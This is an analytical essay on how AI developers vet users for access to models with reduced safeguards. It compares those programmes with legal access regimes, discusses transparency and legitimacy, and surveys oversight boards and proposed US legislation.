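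The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, stores research participants' genetic and health information in controlled-access databases. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), published on 2 April, announced a ban on access by institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The ban took effect two days later and was meant to protect Americans' sensitive data from misuse by foreign adversaries.

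Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that NIH also ended ongoing projects. The databases cover subjects including cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development, and scientists in China had heavily used one on cancer statistics. A team in Shanghai halfway through a study of tumour survival lost its data, however carefully it had handled them.

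NIH's rule restricts access based on an institution's location, not its researchers' citizenship. An American at a university in Shanghai loses access, while a Chinese citizen at a university in Ohio can still apply. This makes sense if NIH fears that a foreign government will order a local institution to hand over its data. Location is a better proxy for that danger than nationality, though the rule also excludes many institutions that no government would approach.

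The country lists also reflect each rule's purpose. China has never been on the US terrorism list, so a Chinese citizen with a US work visa can get approval to handle anthrax, subject to the FBI's other checks, but a hospital in China can't get NIH's cancer data. The data can't kill people as a pathogen can, but officials expect a foreign state to want it more.

### What an applicant gains from a legal text

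Anthropic and OpenAI can change their criteria by editing a web page. Legal criteria are harder to change and easier to contest.

| | AI developers' cyber programmes | Platform data under Article 40(4) | US select agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, sometimes with the government | A national regulator | The laboratory judges need, and the government can exclude the person |
| Who sets the criteria | The developer | EU legislators, with details from the Commission | Congress, with the terrorism list from the State Department |
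| What a refused applicant can do | Try again, if the developer allows it | Read the reasons and go to a national court | Ask for a review and then go to court |
| What outsiders can see | The published guide | The law and a summary of each approved request | The law and the list of agents |

Applicants can hold officials to rules written in law. A researcher who meets all the conditions of Article 40 can insist on the words "shall grant", whereas applicants couldn't hold Anthropic to the grounds for refusal that it removed from its guide. The researcher also gets reasons for the decision. Goanta and Iamnitchi published the reasons they received, so other applicants could learn from them.

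Public criteria can still be crude or unfair, and courts will usually enforce them anyway. A judge can decide whether a scientist was ever committed to a mental institution, but can't strike down that criterion for predicting misuse poorly without a constitutional ground. The scientist has a better chance of persuading Congress to change the rule. That may take decades, but she can identify the rule and the legislators who could repeal it.

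Legislators can also be slow to correct plain mistakes. The U.S. House of Representatives has traced how section 175b's reference to the list of select agents changed as officials reorganised the regulations. By 2018 the section pointed to the wrong parts, and a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge against a man accused of possessing the poison ricin without registration. Congress fixed the reference in July 2019, about 14 years after it went wrong, but left the section's ban on anyone ever committed to a mental institution as it was in 2001.

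## Whether vetting moves developers' choices out of public view

When a developer lifts safeguards only for approved users, its important choices may move from the model's behaviour, which anyone can test, to admission decisions that hardly anyone sees. There is some support for this worry. The Dutch team that asked for TikTok data could publish the regulator's reasons for refusing them, while a security researcher whom OpenAI refuses has only a short standard message to publish.

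The worry is that developers make their choices when they vet users and that the public can't see those choices. Either part could be true without the other. A developer might decide everything at admission and publish each decision, as many courts do. Or it might refuse the same requests from everyone, using a filter whose rules it never explains.

### How much now depends on admission

Where a user's approval matters more than the wording of a request, developers now control use mainly by choosing whom to admit. In Anthropic's test of cyber operations, for example, the safeguards blocked every attempt made without approval and none made under Red Team Access. OpenAI went further in biology by training GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated questions, so it relies mostly on admission to control how that model is used.

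For everyday tasks, whether users get help still depends on the model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic tells customers that they don't need approval to review code, patch known issues or sort security alerts. Approval sometimes makes no difference to the safeguards, since members of Daybreak Blue get the same ones on GPT-6.2 Astra as everybody else. The claim about authority is therefore true of the most dangerous dual-use work, but of little else that people ask these models to do.

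Customers make some of the admission decisions. Once Anthropic approves a company on the Enterprise plan, the company's administrator decides which roles get access. If the administrator leaves out a tester, she is no better off than one Anthropic refused, and Anthropic may never know she was excluded.

### What outsiders can test

Suppose a researcher suspects that a public model helps people who write in English more readily than people who write in Swahili. She can test this without the developer's help by writing 100 requests about securing a small company's network, translating them, sending both sets and comparing the refusals. Anyone who doubts her result can repeat the test, although the developer may change the model overnight, and a refusal doesn't show which part of a request caused it.

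Suppose she suspects that a trusted-access programme favours Americans over Kenyans. Social scientists look for this kind of bias among employers by sending matched applications from invented people. She can't do that, because Anthropic and OpenAI check government identity documents, and forging one is a crime. She would have to recruit real applicants with similar experience. If the programme approved 80% of Americans and 60% of Kenyans, she would need about 80 of each for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The developer could check for a difference by counting the decisions in its own files.

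Normally only the applicant and the developer see a refusal, and a refused firm has little reason to tell its clients. Approvals become public more often because firms like to announce them. Lagonsin (2026) reported one in the trade press, in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*. The company Fintable posted the approval email it received from Anthropic, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026).

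This makes the public record misleading. If a programme approves 140 of 200 applicants, and one in five of those approved announces it while one in 30 of those refused complains online, outsiders see 28 approvals and two refusals. They might conclude that the programme admits 93% of applicants when it admits 70%.

### Five layers of visibility

A programme can be open in some respects and closed in others, so it helps to separate five things a developer could disclose:

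- the criteria, meaning the conditions and evidence that count
- the weights, meaning how much each criterion counts
- individual decisions, meaning who got in and who didn't
- the reasons for a decision, at least to the applicant
- totals, meaning how many people applied and got in, by country and type of applicant

The table places the developers' programmes on these layers according to what the developers have published. "None known" means no disclosure has been found.

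| Programme | Criteria | Weights | Individual decisions | Reasons | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Detailed, by tier and type of applicant | None known | Some members announce their approval | Anthropic promises a decision, but no explanation | None known |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Exact on account security, broad on trust, risk and contribution | None known | OpenAI names some partners | Given for failures of plan or account security, withheld for identity checks | In April, a plan for "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams |
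| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Tests of governance, security and beneficial use | None known | OpenAI names some customers | None known | None known |
| Anthropic's life sciences programme | General description | None known | None known | None known | Perhaps an overall count |
| Project Glasswing, before October | A general principle | None known | Anthropic named eleven partners | Most of those passed over had never been able to apply | About 200 members in more than 15 countries, which Anthropic wouldn't list |

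Developers disclose their admission criteria far more fully than anything else about vetting. Anthropic's guide specifies which certificates a small testing firm needs, but not how many such firms Anthropic has admitted.

Even detailed criteria leave a lot open when the developer doesn't say how much each one counts. OpenAI's Daybreak application form asks organisations whether they are a government entity, so the answer presumably matters, but an applicant can't tell whether "yes" helps. OpenAI also writes that a contract or purchase alone doesn't guarantee access, but a large contract could still help, and outsiders have no figures to check whether it does.

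It is possible to supply the missing layers, since the EU requires summaries of approved requests for platform data and has reported the number of applications. The risk of account theft may justify hiding members' names, but it hardly applies to totals.

### What academic programmes publish

In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026), a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, looked at a related group of programmes more systematically. She collected the public terms, as of 19 September, of 15 routes by which academic and non-profit researchers can get AI models, credits or computing power. She kept ten, dropping three because their deadlines had passed and two because their pages offered general cloud computing without mentioning AI.

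Lavinda found only three hidden prerequisites across all ten programmes, though she had expected many. She defined these as steps that the procedure required but the eligibility rules left out, and that a researcher couldn't complete alone. Nine programmes stated explicit eligibility criteria, and five admitted only certain types of institution. The missing information mostly concerned what happens after admission. Seven programmes gave no measure of use or outcome, and six didn't state how long access lasts.

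The failed hypothesis counts against the suspicion that developers hide their real conditions in the paperwork, but it doesn't rule out unpublished conditions. Lavinda worked from public documents, which wouldn't show a reviewer's private preference for famous universities.

Her figures also need some care. AI models helped with the coding, in two passes over the same documents. The passes agreed completely on which programmes filter by institution, but one recorded 54 eligibility conditions and the other 37. Agreement on that count was 0.23 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was almost as low, at 0.28, on whether a researcher could go straight from an award to the intended use. Lavinda reports that eight or nine programmes didn't clearly establish such a path, but this includes programmes where the path was merely possible or unclear.

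Most of the ten programmes offer ordinary access, such as free subscriptions, with the safeguards in place. Only Anthropic's life sciences programme vets people for access with reduced safeguards. Its approvals last a year, or about six months for high-risk access. Neither coding pass found any measure of use or outcome for this programme, although one found a figure for how much access Anthropic had granted.

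Lavinda also followed her own award through a US university. She had a workspace with 25 places, and the provider's terms let her add members of her laboratory, but the university required staff to consult its technology department before acquiring even a free AI tool. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data and received an automated ticket, but 18 days later she had no substantive answer. A developer could count an award like hers as access granted while the research team was still waiting for permission, although one participant's account can't show how common such delays are. Applicants to OpenAI's biology programmes could face the same delay, because they also need institutional authorisation.

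### Where the behaviour specifications stop

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long behaviour specifications, which describe how their models should act. Lifting a model's safeguards changes its behaviour more than most of the instructions in these documents do, so a reader might expect them to explain who qualifies.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules. Below them are system-level rules, which OpenAI may vary with the product or with characteristics of the user. OpenAI gives age as an example, and verified employment as a penetration tester could be another. The *Model Spec* also sets red lines for all deployments, including a ban on helping anyone create cyber or biological weapons. These limit what even an approved user may do, but they don't settle who should be approved, or whether an exploit written for an authorised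 test is a cyber weapon.

OpenAI does put one rule about types of user in the Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a section that adds safeguards for teenagers under 18. The rules that remove safeguards for professionals are on help pages and application forms instead. OpenAI's explanation for leaving such matters out is that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", and that monitoring and policy enforcement are separate layers.

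That is a reasonable way to organise documents. But OpenAI also argues there that public clarity matters for fairness, because people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and to be able to question it. A refused Daybreak applicant has the same need, because the refusal determines how the model will treat her requests from then on, whichever document contains the rule.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values: fidelity to human intent, reducing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists changes concerning context, oversight and side effects, among other things, but no rule on lifting safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally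 the same. So the revision apparently didn't add admission rules to the Spec.

Anthropic says at the start of *Claude's Constitution* that the document covers "mainline, general-access" models, and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it. It is unclear whether the document covers Claude Mythos, because access to Mythos is restricted but its underlying model is the same as Fable's.

In its constitution, Anthropic says it generally prefers to give Claude good judgment instead of strict rules. It makes an exception where mistakes are severe enough to make predictability critical, or where a lack of firm commitments would reward people for trying to manipulate the decision. Vetting fits both conditions quite well, since a wrongful approval could help someone attack a hospital and applicants have a strong incentive to tell reviewers what they want to hear. By that reasoning, Anthropic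 should admit people by firm rules, but its lists of proofs don't bind it.

Anthropic tries to explain to Claude the reasons for any rule it wants Claude to follow, but it does not promise to explain its admission rules to the people it turns down.

The specifications also handle changes better than the admission pages do, in a way developers could copy. OpenAI keeps a public log of revisions to the Spec and announces them in its release notes, as Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records for August and October. The current cyber guide mentions the move to three tiers but not the removal of the grounds for refusal that Anthropic used to list, so only someone who had kept the old copy would notice the removal.

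OpenAI also illustrates the Spec with difficult requests near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers, and shows a good and a bad response to each. A developer could do the same with invented applicants, such as a freelancer who has reported fifty flaws but has no company, or a two-person firm whose clients forbid it to name them. If the developer published ten such cases with its decisions and reasons, applicants would learn a good deal about how it weighs its criteria, and an impostor would have less to work with than if it published a formula for scoring applications.

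Outside readers value these documents partly for their examples. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, calls Claude's constitution a meaningful contribution to transparency and accountability. He mentions its examples and ranking of priorities, though he thinks Anthropic could have done more.

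### The case that vetting reduces developers' power

Supporters of vetting can reply that when a model refuses everyone, the developer overrules every professional who needed help, and nobody can apply for an exception. Vetting lets at least some of them work. OpenAI wrote of its GPT-5.5 programme that its classifiers block approved defenders less often when they do authorised work. AppSec Santa reports that its author had a request blocked one morning in spring and got Anthropic's approval that afternoon.

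This reply is correct about how many people a developer stops. If 1,000 honest testers need help with exploits, a uniform refusal stops all of them, while a programme that approves 700 stops 300. Anyone who measures a developer's power by the number of people it stops should prefer the programme.

But the programme now lets the developer choose which 700 to admit. A developer that refuses everyone can't use access to reward a large customer, disadvantage a competitor or favour an ally of its home government. The developer can also withdraw access later, so a firm that has built its business on that access may hesitate to criticise the developer. Vetting therefore tends to mean that a developer blocks less work but has more discretion over individuals. How much that discretion matters depends on whether outsiders can see how the developer uses it.

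Supporters also have a good point about clarity. Somebody blocked by a filter has to guess what triggered it, whereas Anthropic's guide tells applicants the tiers, the proof required and the expected waiting times. The email to Fintable states in one sentence that the filters will no longer block dual-use work, such as basic penetration testing, by default. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the researcher whom OpenAI refused calls Anthropic's process "very clear and smooth", though he is somewhat partial because Anthropic had approved him instantly.

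Clear instructions help applicants most before a decision. Afterwards, people may learn more from a filter than from vetting. A user whose prompt triggers a filter can reword it several times in a minute and work out roughly where the boundary is. An applicant whom Anthropic refuses must wait seven days to try again, without necessarily knowing what to change. Anthropic lets applicants download a copy of what they submitted, so a refused tester could show it to a lawyer or a journalist, though neither could see how the reviewer had judged it.

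### Publishing totals and checking files

Totals would be the easiest missing layer to publish, but a developer would have to break them down properly. In an invented example, reviewers approve 80% of firms and 40% of individuals, whatever their country.

| | Firms approved | Individuals approved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 72 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 76% |
| Country B | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 48% |

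A report by country alone would suggest discrimination against country B. The full table shows that reviewers treat the two countries alike but prefer firms, which causes the gap. People could then debate that preference, which may be unfair to a country with few established firms. The developer could merge very small groups with others so that nobody can identify an applicant.

Outside pressure might persuade companies to publish such figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) belongs to a series that scores AI companies on what they disclose. It came out in December 2025, two months before OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, so it can't have scored any of the programmes in the table of layers. Some of the 100 indicators in the first edition, from 2023, covered similar disclosures about ordinary users: whether a company states who may use its model, whether it justifies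 enforcement against a user, and whether it reports use by region. For the second edition, 14 companies submitted reports that included some information they had not disclosed before. Indicators for reduced-safeguard access might also prompt new disclosures.

Totals wouldn't show whether a particular decision was sensible, and publishing whole application files would expose clients and security arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that because AI companies legitimately keep many details confidential, independent auditors should examine the non-public information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. To apply this to admission, an auditor could draw 100 files at random, have other experts decide them again without seeing the outcomes, and report how often they disagreed with the developer.

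Audits can have the same weakness as the programmes. Brundage and colleagues note that when developers now give outside assessors non-public information, the contract terms are rarely visible and the developer can substantially influence what the assessors examine and publish. Their proposal focuses on safety and security. An auditor with only that task would look for people the developer should have kept out, so the contract would also have to cover people who were wrongly refused.

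## Who has the standing to set the criteria

An audit confirming that Anthropic applies its admission rule consistently wouldn't show that Anthropic was entitled to write it. Legitimacy is the rightful standing to make a decision that binds or excludes others. It is separate from making the decision well, so an elected government may have it even when it decides badly, while a careful company may lack it.

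Some people would let developers set the criteria, at least for now. Others prefer governments or an independent body. Critics of gatekeeping want as few criteria as possible, with access for everyone unless there is a strong reason to refuse.

### Whether refusing a customer is a form of governing

The question of standing might not apply here, because a company that declines to sell something usually isn't governing anyone. If a locksmith refuses to teach a stranger to pick locks, people don't ask what gives the locksmith the authority to refuse. Anthropic doesn't fine or imprison the testers it turns away, and they keep the tools they already had.

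This reply works for most products, but it is weaker when customers have no alternative. English common law long required innkeepers to take in travellers who could pay, partly because a traveller turned away at night might find no other shelter. In April 2026 a bank outside Project Glasswing probably had no equal substitute for Mythos Preview. The bank's customers shared the risk, though they had not asked Anthropic for anything. Anthropic's refusals mattered less once OpenAI had a comparable model. But if both companies demand the same certificates, a tester without them cannot use either company's model.

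The developer's power over approved users is closer to that of an ordinary government. It tells them which systems they may attack, keeps records of what they do, and can punish them by cutting off a tool their business depends on. Admission is therefore partly a sale and partly a form of government. A small developer with many competitors may refuse anyone it likes, within discrimination law, but one of two or three suppliers of something hospitals need requires a stronger justification for refusing someone.

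### Knowing better, serving people's reasons, and explaining

Developers often appeal to what they know about their models. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others what should be done does not by itself give anyone a right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He adds that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the relevant experts are.

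Few people would dispute that Anthropic knows how well Mythos writes exploits, but many would doubt that it knows whether a port in Kenya should wait behind a bank in New York for access. Estlund is mainly concerned with the authority to command, however, and a refused applicant hasn't been commanded to do anything. His argument removes one justification for a developer's power, but the developer may have another, such as responsibility for its own product.

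In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate over someone if she would better follow the reasons she already has by accepting its directives than by relying on her own judgment. For example, a driver has reason not to crash, and she is more likely to avoid a crash by obeying traffic lights than by assessing each junction herself.

A penetration tester has reason to protect her clients and to avoid putting strangers at risk. She can't prove her honesty by declaring it, so she also has reason to accept some outside check, even one that might wrongly refuse her. But Raz's account gives much less support to OpenAI's practice of weighing an applicant's contribution to security. A student who wants to protect her family's shop doesn't follow her own reasons better by giving way to a consultant with hospital clients, unless places are so scarce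 that she would be taking one from a hospital. On Raz's view, authority can also cover one subject and not another, so a developer might have authority over account security but not over which hospital gets priority.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that people who use computational systems to exercise power must be able to explain their decisions to the political community as well as to the individuals affected. Reasonably competent members of that community must be able to tell whether someone has the right to the power and is using it properly. A detailed private email to a refused applicant wouldn't meet this standard, because the public still couldn't tell whether OpenAI favours its large customers. Publishing admission totals and the weight of each criterion would help more.

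Lazar's requirement is hard for companies with customers in most countries to meet, because it isn't obvious which political community they must answer to. Even if a company explained every refusal perfectly, it might still be the wrong body to decide.

### Developers, for as long as no law does the job

The best argument for letting developers set the criteria is that they made the models and can't avoid choosing who gets them. It doesn't depend on their expertise. They are in the position of a chemist who makes a new poison that is also useful in medicine, in a country with no law on such things. She has to decide whether to give it to everyone who asks, to some people or to nobody. Giving it to everyone would be reckless, but withholding it entirely would harm patients. Because she made it, she has a duty to keep it away from people she has reason to think dangerous, even though nobody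 appointed her to decide.

Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. These laws mostly concern how a company manages risk, not which customers it should admit.

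Federal policy leaves the same gap. In September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump, but it is voluntary and he has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). By its own terms, his executive order of 2 June does not authorise mandatory licensing for releasing or distributing new models, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

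Responsibility for a product justifies only some criteria for deciding who gets it. A chemist's duty to prevent harm allows her to turn away someone likely to poison people, but it doesn't entitle her to give priority to her biggest customer or to patients from countries she admires. Similarly, a developer's responsibility for its model justifies checking applicants' identity and account security more than it justifies ranking them by the importance of their work.

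The main objection is that a developer who sets the criteria "for now" may keep setting them for a long time. It profits from large customers and may compete with some applicants, so it has little incentive to give up control. Anthropic, for example, could answer this objection by announcing that any criterion ranking applicants by value will lapse after a year unless an outside body endorses it. Until then, it could draw lots among applicants who pass the safety checks. Without such a commitment, the argument from necessity weakens each month, because the company has had more time to arrange something better.

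### Why a modest criterion is still political

If Anthropic tried to avoid controversy by adopting the widely shared principle of helping democracies defend themselves first, it would have to decide which states are democratic enough. Political scientists disagree about how to measure democracy, and measuring it is hardest while a government is changing. If an allied government started jailing judges, Anthropic would have to decide when the country loses access to the models, and whether its hospitals lose access too.

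Some states have two rival governments. If both ask for help protecting the ministries they control, Anthropic can choose one or refuse both, and refusing both favours whichever is already stronger. A powerful autocracy might also press a smaller country to pass on the smaller country's access, so Anthropic would have to judge whether that country could resist.

Anthropic could adopt a narrower, seemingly safer principle by ignoring forms of government and choosing credible defenders, meaning people with the skill and the will to protect important systems. But people could sensibly disagree about who those defenders are, and no test of technical skill could settle the disagreement. Staff in San Francisco may think of the companies behind infrastructure that Americans use, while a citizen of a mid-sized country might put more trust in her national cybersecurity agency.

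Having no political criterion doesn't solve the problem either. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should identify and prevent human rights harms linked to their activities. A developer that sold access to officers it knew were planning a coup could hardly defend itself by saying it treats all customers alike.

Charities decide which countries to help, and companies leave countries whose governments they find abhorrent. Both make political judgments, and few people think they need an election first. It is therefore too strong to conclude from the cases above that no private company has the legitimacy to make such choices. The argument works only if those affected depend on the company and have no good alternative. That was roughly true of Glasswing in April, but it is less true of a tester who can choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

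### Governments, and the people who elect them

Governments have a stronger claim because citizens can vote them out and sue them, and legislators can question them. They are also responsible for protecting a rural hospital whether or not it is anybody's customer. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews of models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His point about clearances applies at least as well to reviews of customers.

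In 2026, elections did little to make the US government accountable for its decisions about AI access and testing, because voters can't judge officials by rules they haven't seen. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that Trump's June order provides no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get a model early. Officials finished a framework for testing models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House still hadn't published it by September.

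Defenders of government can rightly reply that Congress could fix this by requiring published criteria, reasons and appeals, but that supports legislation more than it supports officials acting alone. Estlund defends the authority of democratic procedures, and a list that a commerce secretary can change at any time is only distantly connected to such a procedure.

Government capacity is another difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a rule requiring the government to assess models could be enforced only as far as the agency's staff and tools allowed. It puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five, few enough that the government could assess their models faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Admission involves thousands of applicants, so officials might reasonably set the criteria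 and leave most individual decisions to others.

### One government deciding for foreigners

The argument against companies setting political criteria also applies to a single national government that decides for people abroad. If US officials delay a Brazilian payments company's access to a model, they are deciding for people who elected neither Congress nor Anthropic. The officials may even be worse judges of Brazil's needs than Anthropic, because Anthropic wants Brazilian customers, while an American official isn't accountable to Brazilian voters and takes the blame if something goes wrong in the US.

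A defender of the US government could point out that states often refuse to sell fighter aircraft, and that nobody thinks the refused buyer deserves a vote. This argument establishes a right to withhold something dangerous from foreigners, but not a right to govern them. Brazil has no duty to accept the decision as fair and may buy elsewhere, perhaps from China. The argument also applies better to a tool for attack than to a product that returns only repairs.

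Foreigners have a weaker claim than citizens to take part in the decision, but they still have some claim to consistent treatment and an explanation. Governments could also share the decision. Germany's cybersecurity agency might vouch for a German hospital's identity and need, while the developer and US officials judged only the danger of theft or misuse. US law on dangerous pathogens similarly divides the work between the laboratory and the FBI.

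Sharing admission decisions with an applicant's home government fails when that government is the threat. Exiled journalists who want to protect their phones from their own country's spies can't ask its government to vouch for them. They would need a way to apply that doesn't involve any government they fear.

### A board outside the company

An independent body could offer such a route. The fullest working example is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos, propose similar bodies for AI companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026). They want overseers from many parts of the world, with irrevocable funding and fixed, staggered terms. The overseers would apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, and publish their reasons.

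In the podcast discussion *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Yoshino describes how the board's 20 members decide a case. They first ask whether Meta followed its own rules. If it did, they ask whether the rule itself is compatible with international human rights law. Either step could help a freelancer whom Anthropic refused, since a board might find that a reviewer had overlooked her evidence, or that the rule excluding individuals was out of proportion to the danger. Human rights law offers a good deal of guidance on discrimination and fair notice but very little on whether a hospital should come before a bank, so a board would need another standard for ranking applicants.

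Admission suits this kind of review in one respect, because approving or refusing an applicant is a yes-or-no decision, like deciding whether to remove a post. Meta must obey the board on individual posts and, according to Yoshino, has always done so. It complied even when the board ordered it to take down a speech by Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, who could have retaliated by blocking Facebook.

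The number of cases the board can decide is a serious limit. It has issued more than 200 binding decisions in a little over six years, or about 30 a year. If a trusted-access programme refused 3,000 people a year, a board working at that pace would hear about one case in a hundred. It could set precedents, but someone else would have to correct routine errors such as misread passports.

The board's influence on general policy may matter more. Meta must respond to the board's recommendations but needn't adopt them. By the board's count, Meta has wholly or partly adopted about 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino thinks they have had more effect than the binding decisions, many of which corrected obvious mistakes. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has followed the board from outside, was surprised by how useful the recommendations were. For AI access, a recommendation to accept freelancers'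 records of reported flaws would help many more people than a single successful appeal.

Sceptics worry that a company can use such a body to make its power look respectable. Yoshino shared this worry before he joined, and asked repeatedly about binding powers because he didn't want to be "some kind of heat shield for Meta". Companies also have little reason to create a board while their reputations are sound. Klonick reports that other platforms considered the idea and dropped it because they weren't in Meta's position. Yoshino expects that AI companies will also need a crisis before they create one.

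Congress could require a board by law instead of waiting for one to form. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for a dedicated oversight body for frontier AI, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). But an American public regulator would have trouble staying independent of the president. In the summer of 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he may dismiss the heads of independent agencies for any reason, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. A private board might be more independent than a government agency if Congress required it, its funding were secure, and the White House couldn't dismiss its members. It would have less democratic backing, so Congress would need to write the main criteria itself.

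### Open unless there is a reason to close

Critics of gatekeeping think no one should be looking for the right gatekeeper in the first place. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access gives a few companies and agencies control over a technology everyone will depend on, and only briefly delays the spread of its capabilities. It cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. On that estimate, an open equivalent of April's Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027.

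There is also a downside if governments spend the time guarding models instead of repairing systems. While officials were tightening control over Mythos, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Senate appropriators have since sought extra money and protection for its staff, MeriTalk reports. The Stimson Center would put faster repairs and stronger infrastructure first, and continue to support open models, which outsiders can inspect and adapt.

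Limiting who can use a model may reduce outsiders' power to challenge the company that makes it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it told users if a safeguard had switched them to a weaker model, except when the safeguard had detected an attempt to copy Fable through distillation. Those users were switched without being told. Researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. The protest worked because people outside the company could use the model and compare their results. A restricted group of customers might have stayed quiet for fear of losing their approval.

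Restricting a model for a few months can help defenders a great deal by giving them a head start. A hospital that repairs 50 serious flaws a month will fix 300 in six months. But it gains that head start only if it has the model, or if someone else who has it searches the software the hospital uses. If an organisation runs its own code and has no access to the model, the restriction delays both its attackers and its defenders. This is a stronger argument for quickly giving more defenders access than for opening the model to everyone on the first day.

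The objection is stronger in biology, because engineers can sometimes repair software within hours, but nobody can immunize eight billion people that quickly. The Stimson Center is writing mainly about cybersecurity, and even there it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

Broad access also raises the question of standing. A company that releases a dangerous model to everyone imposes a risk on people it never consulted, just as it does when it excludes them from protection. The argument for openness is therefore most persuasive when it puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a capability. They should have to show what harm the restriction prevents and set a date for reviewing it. They would then have to justify keeping each person out, and applicants wouldn't have to show how much good they would do.

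### What the bills in Congress would change

Members of Congress have proposed several outside decision-makers, mostly to judge models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of the provisions it describes sets criteria for a model's users.

Two other proposals would put different people in charge. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the Democratic congresswoman's plan to require public charters for AI companies. Her plan is a framework, not yet a bill. The last column of the table is an inference about how each proposal could affect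 admission.

| Proposal | Who would judge | Possible effect on admission |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Officials could examine a version with fewer safeguards before any customer got it |
| MONITOR Act | A licensing regulator, relying on independent verifiers | A licence might limit which customers could use a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Verifiers could ask whether vetting reduces the risk of catastrophe |
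| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency | The agency could recommend limits on customers, but a model could go ahead if the government missed its deadline |
| National AI Charter | Congress for the largest companies, a new authority for the rest | Board members for workers and the public could question the admission rule |

Jayapal's plan would also stop chartered AI companies from owning pharmaceutical businesses. That might prevent the conflict of interest that arises if Anthropic develops drugs while deciding which drug companies may use Mythos. The deadline in Gottheimer's bill is worth borrowing for some applicants. If reviewers had to either decide on a low-risk defender's application within 30 days or admit the defender, they could no longer refuse applicants by delaying. Automatic admission would be reckless for work on dangerous viruses.

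The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsor Lori Trahan has since revised, comes closest to addressing admission rules. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so giving Mythos to a single approved company would generally count as deployment. The bill considers risk reduction adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The threshold formula for admission has the same form. The bill's definition of adequate doesn't specify how much a benefit to a drug company's shareholders counts against a danger to everyone else.

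The statute covers only catastrophes, meaning incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An attack on one clinic that killed ten people would fall below that threshold. The statute also excludes risks from lawful US government activity. If American officials used a model in a lawful operation that damaged another country's power grid, the harm apparently wouldn't count, which illustrates why foreigners might not accept a US statute as neutral.

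One of its transparency rules could help applicants directly. A large developer would have to publish its framework for managing catastrophic risk and justify any major change within 30 days. If Anthropic had included its grounds for refusing organisations in such a framework, it might have had to explain why it later removed those grounds.

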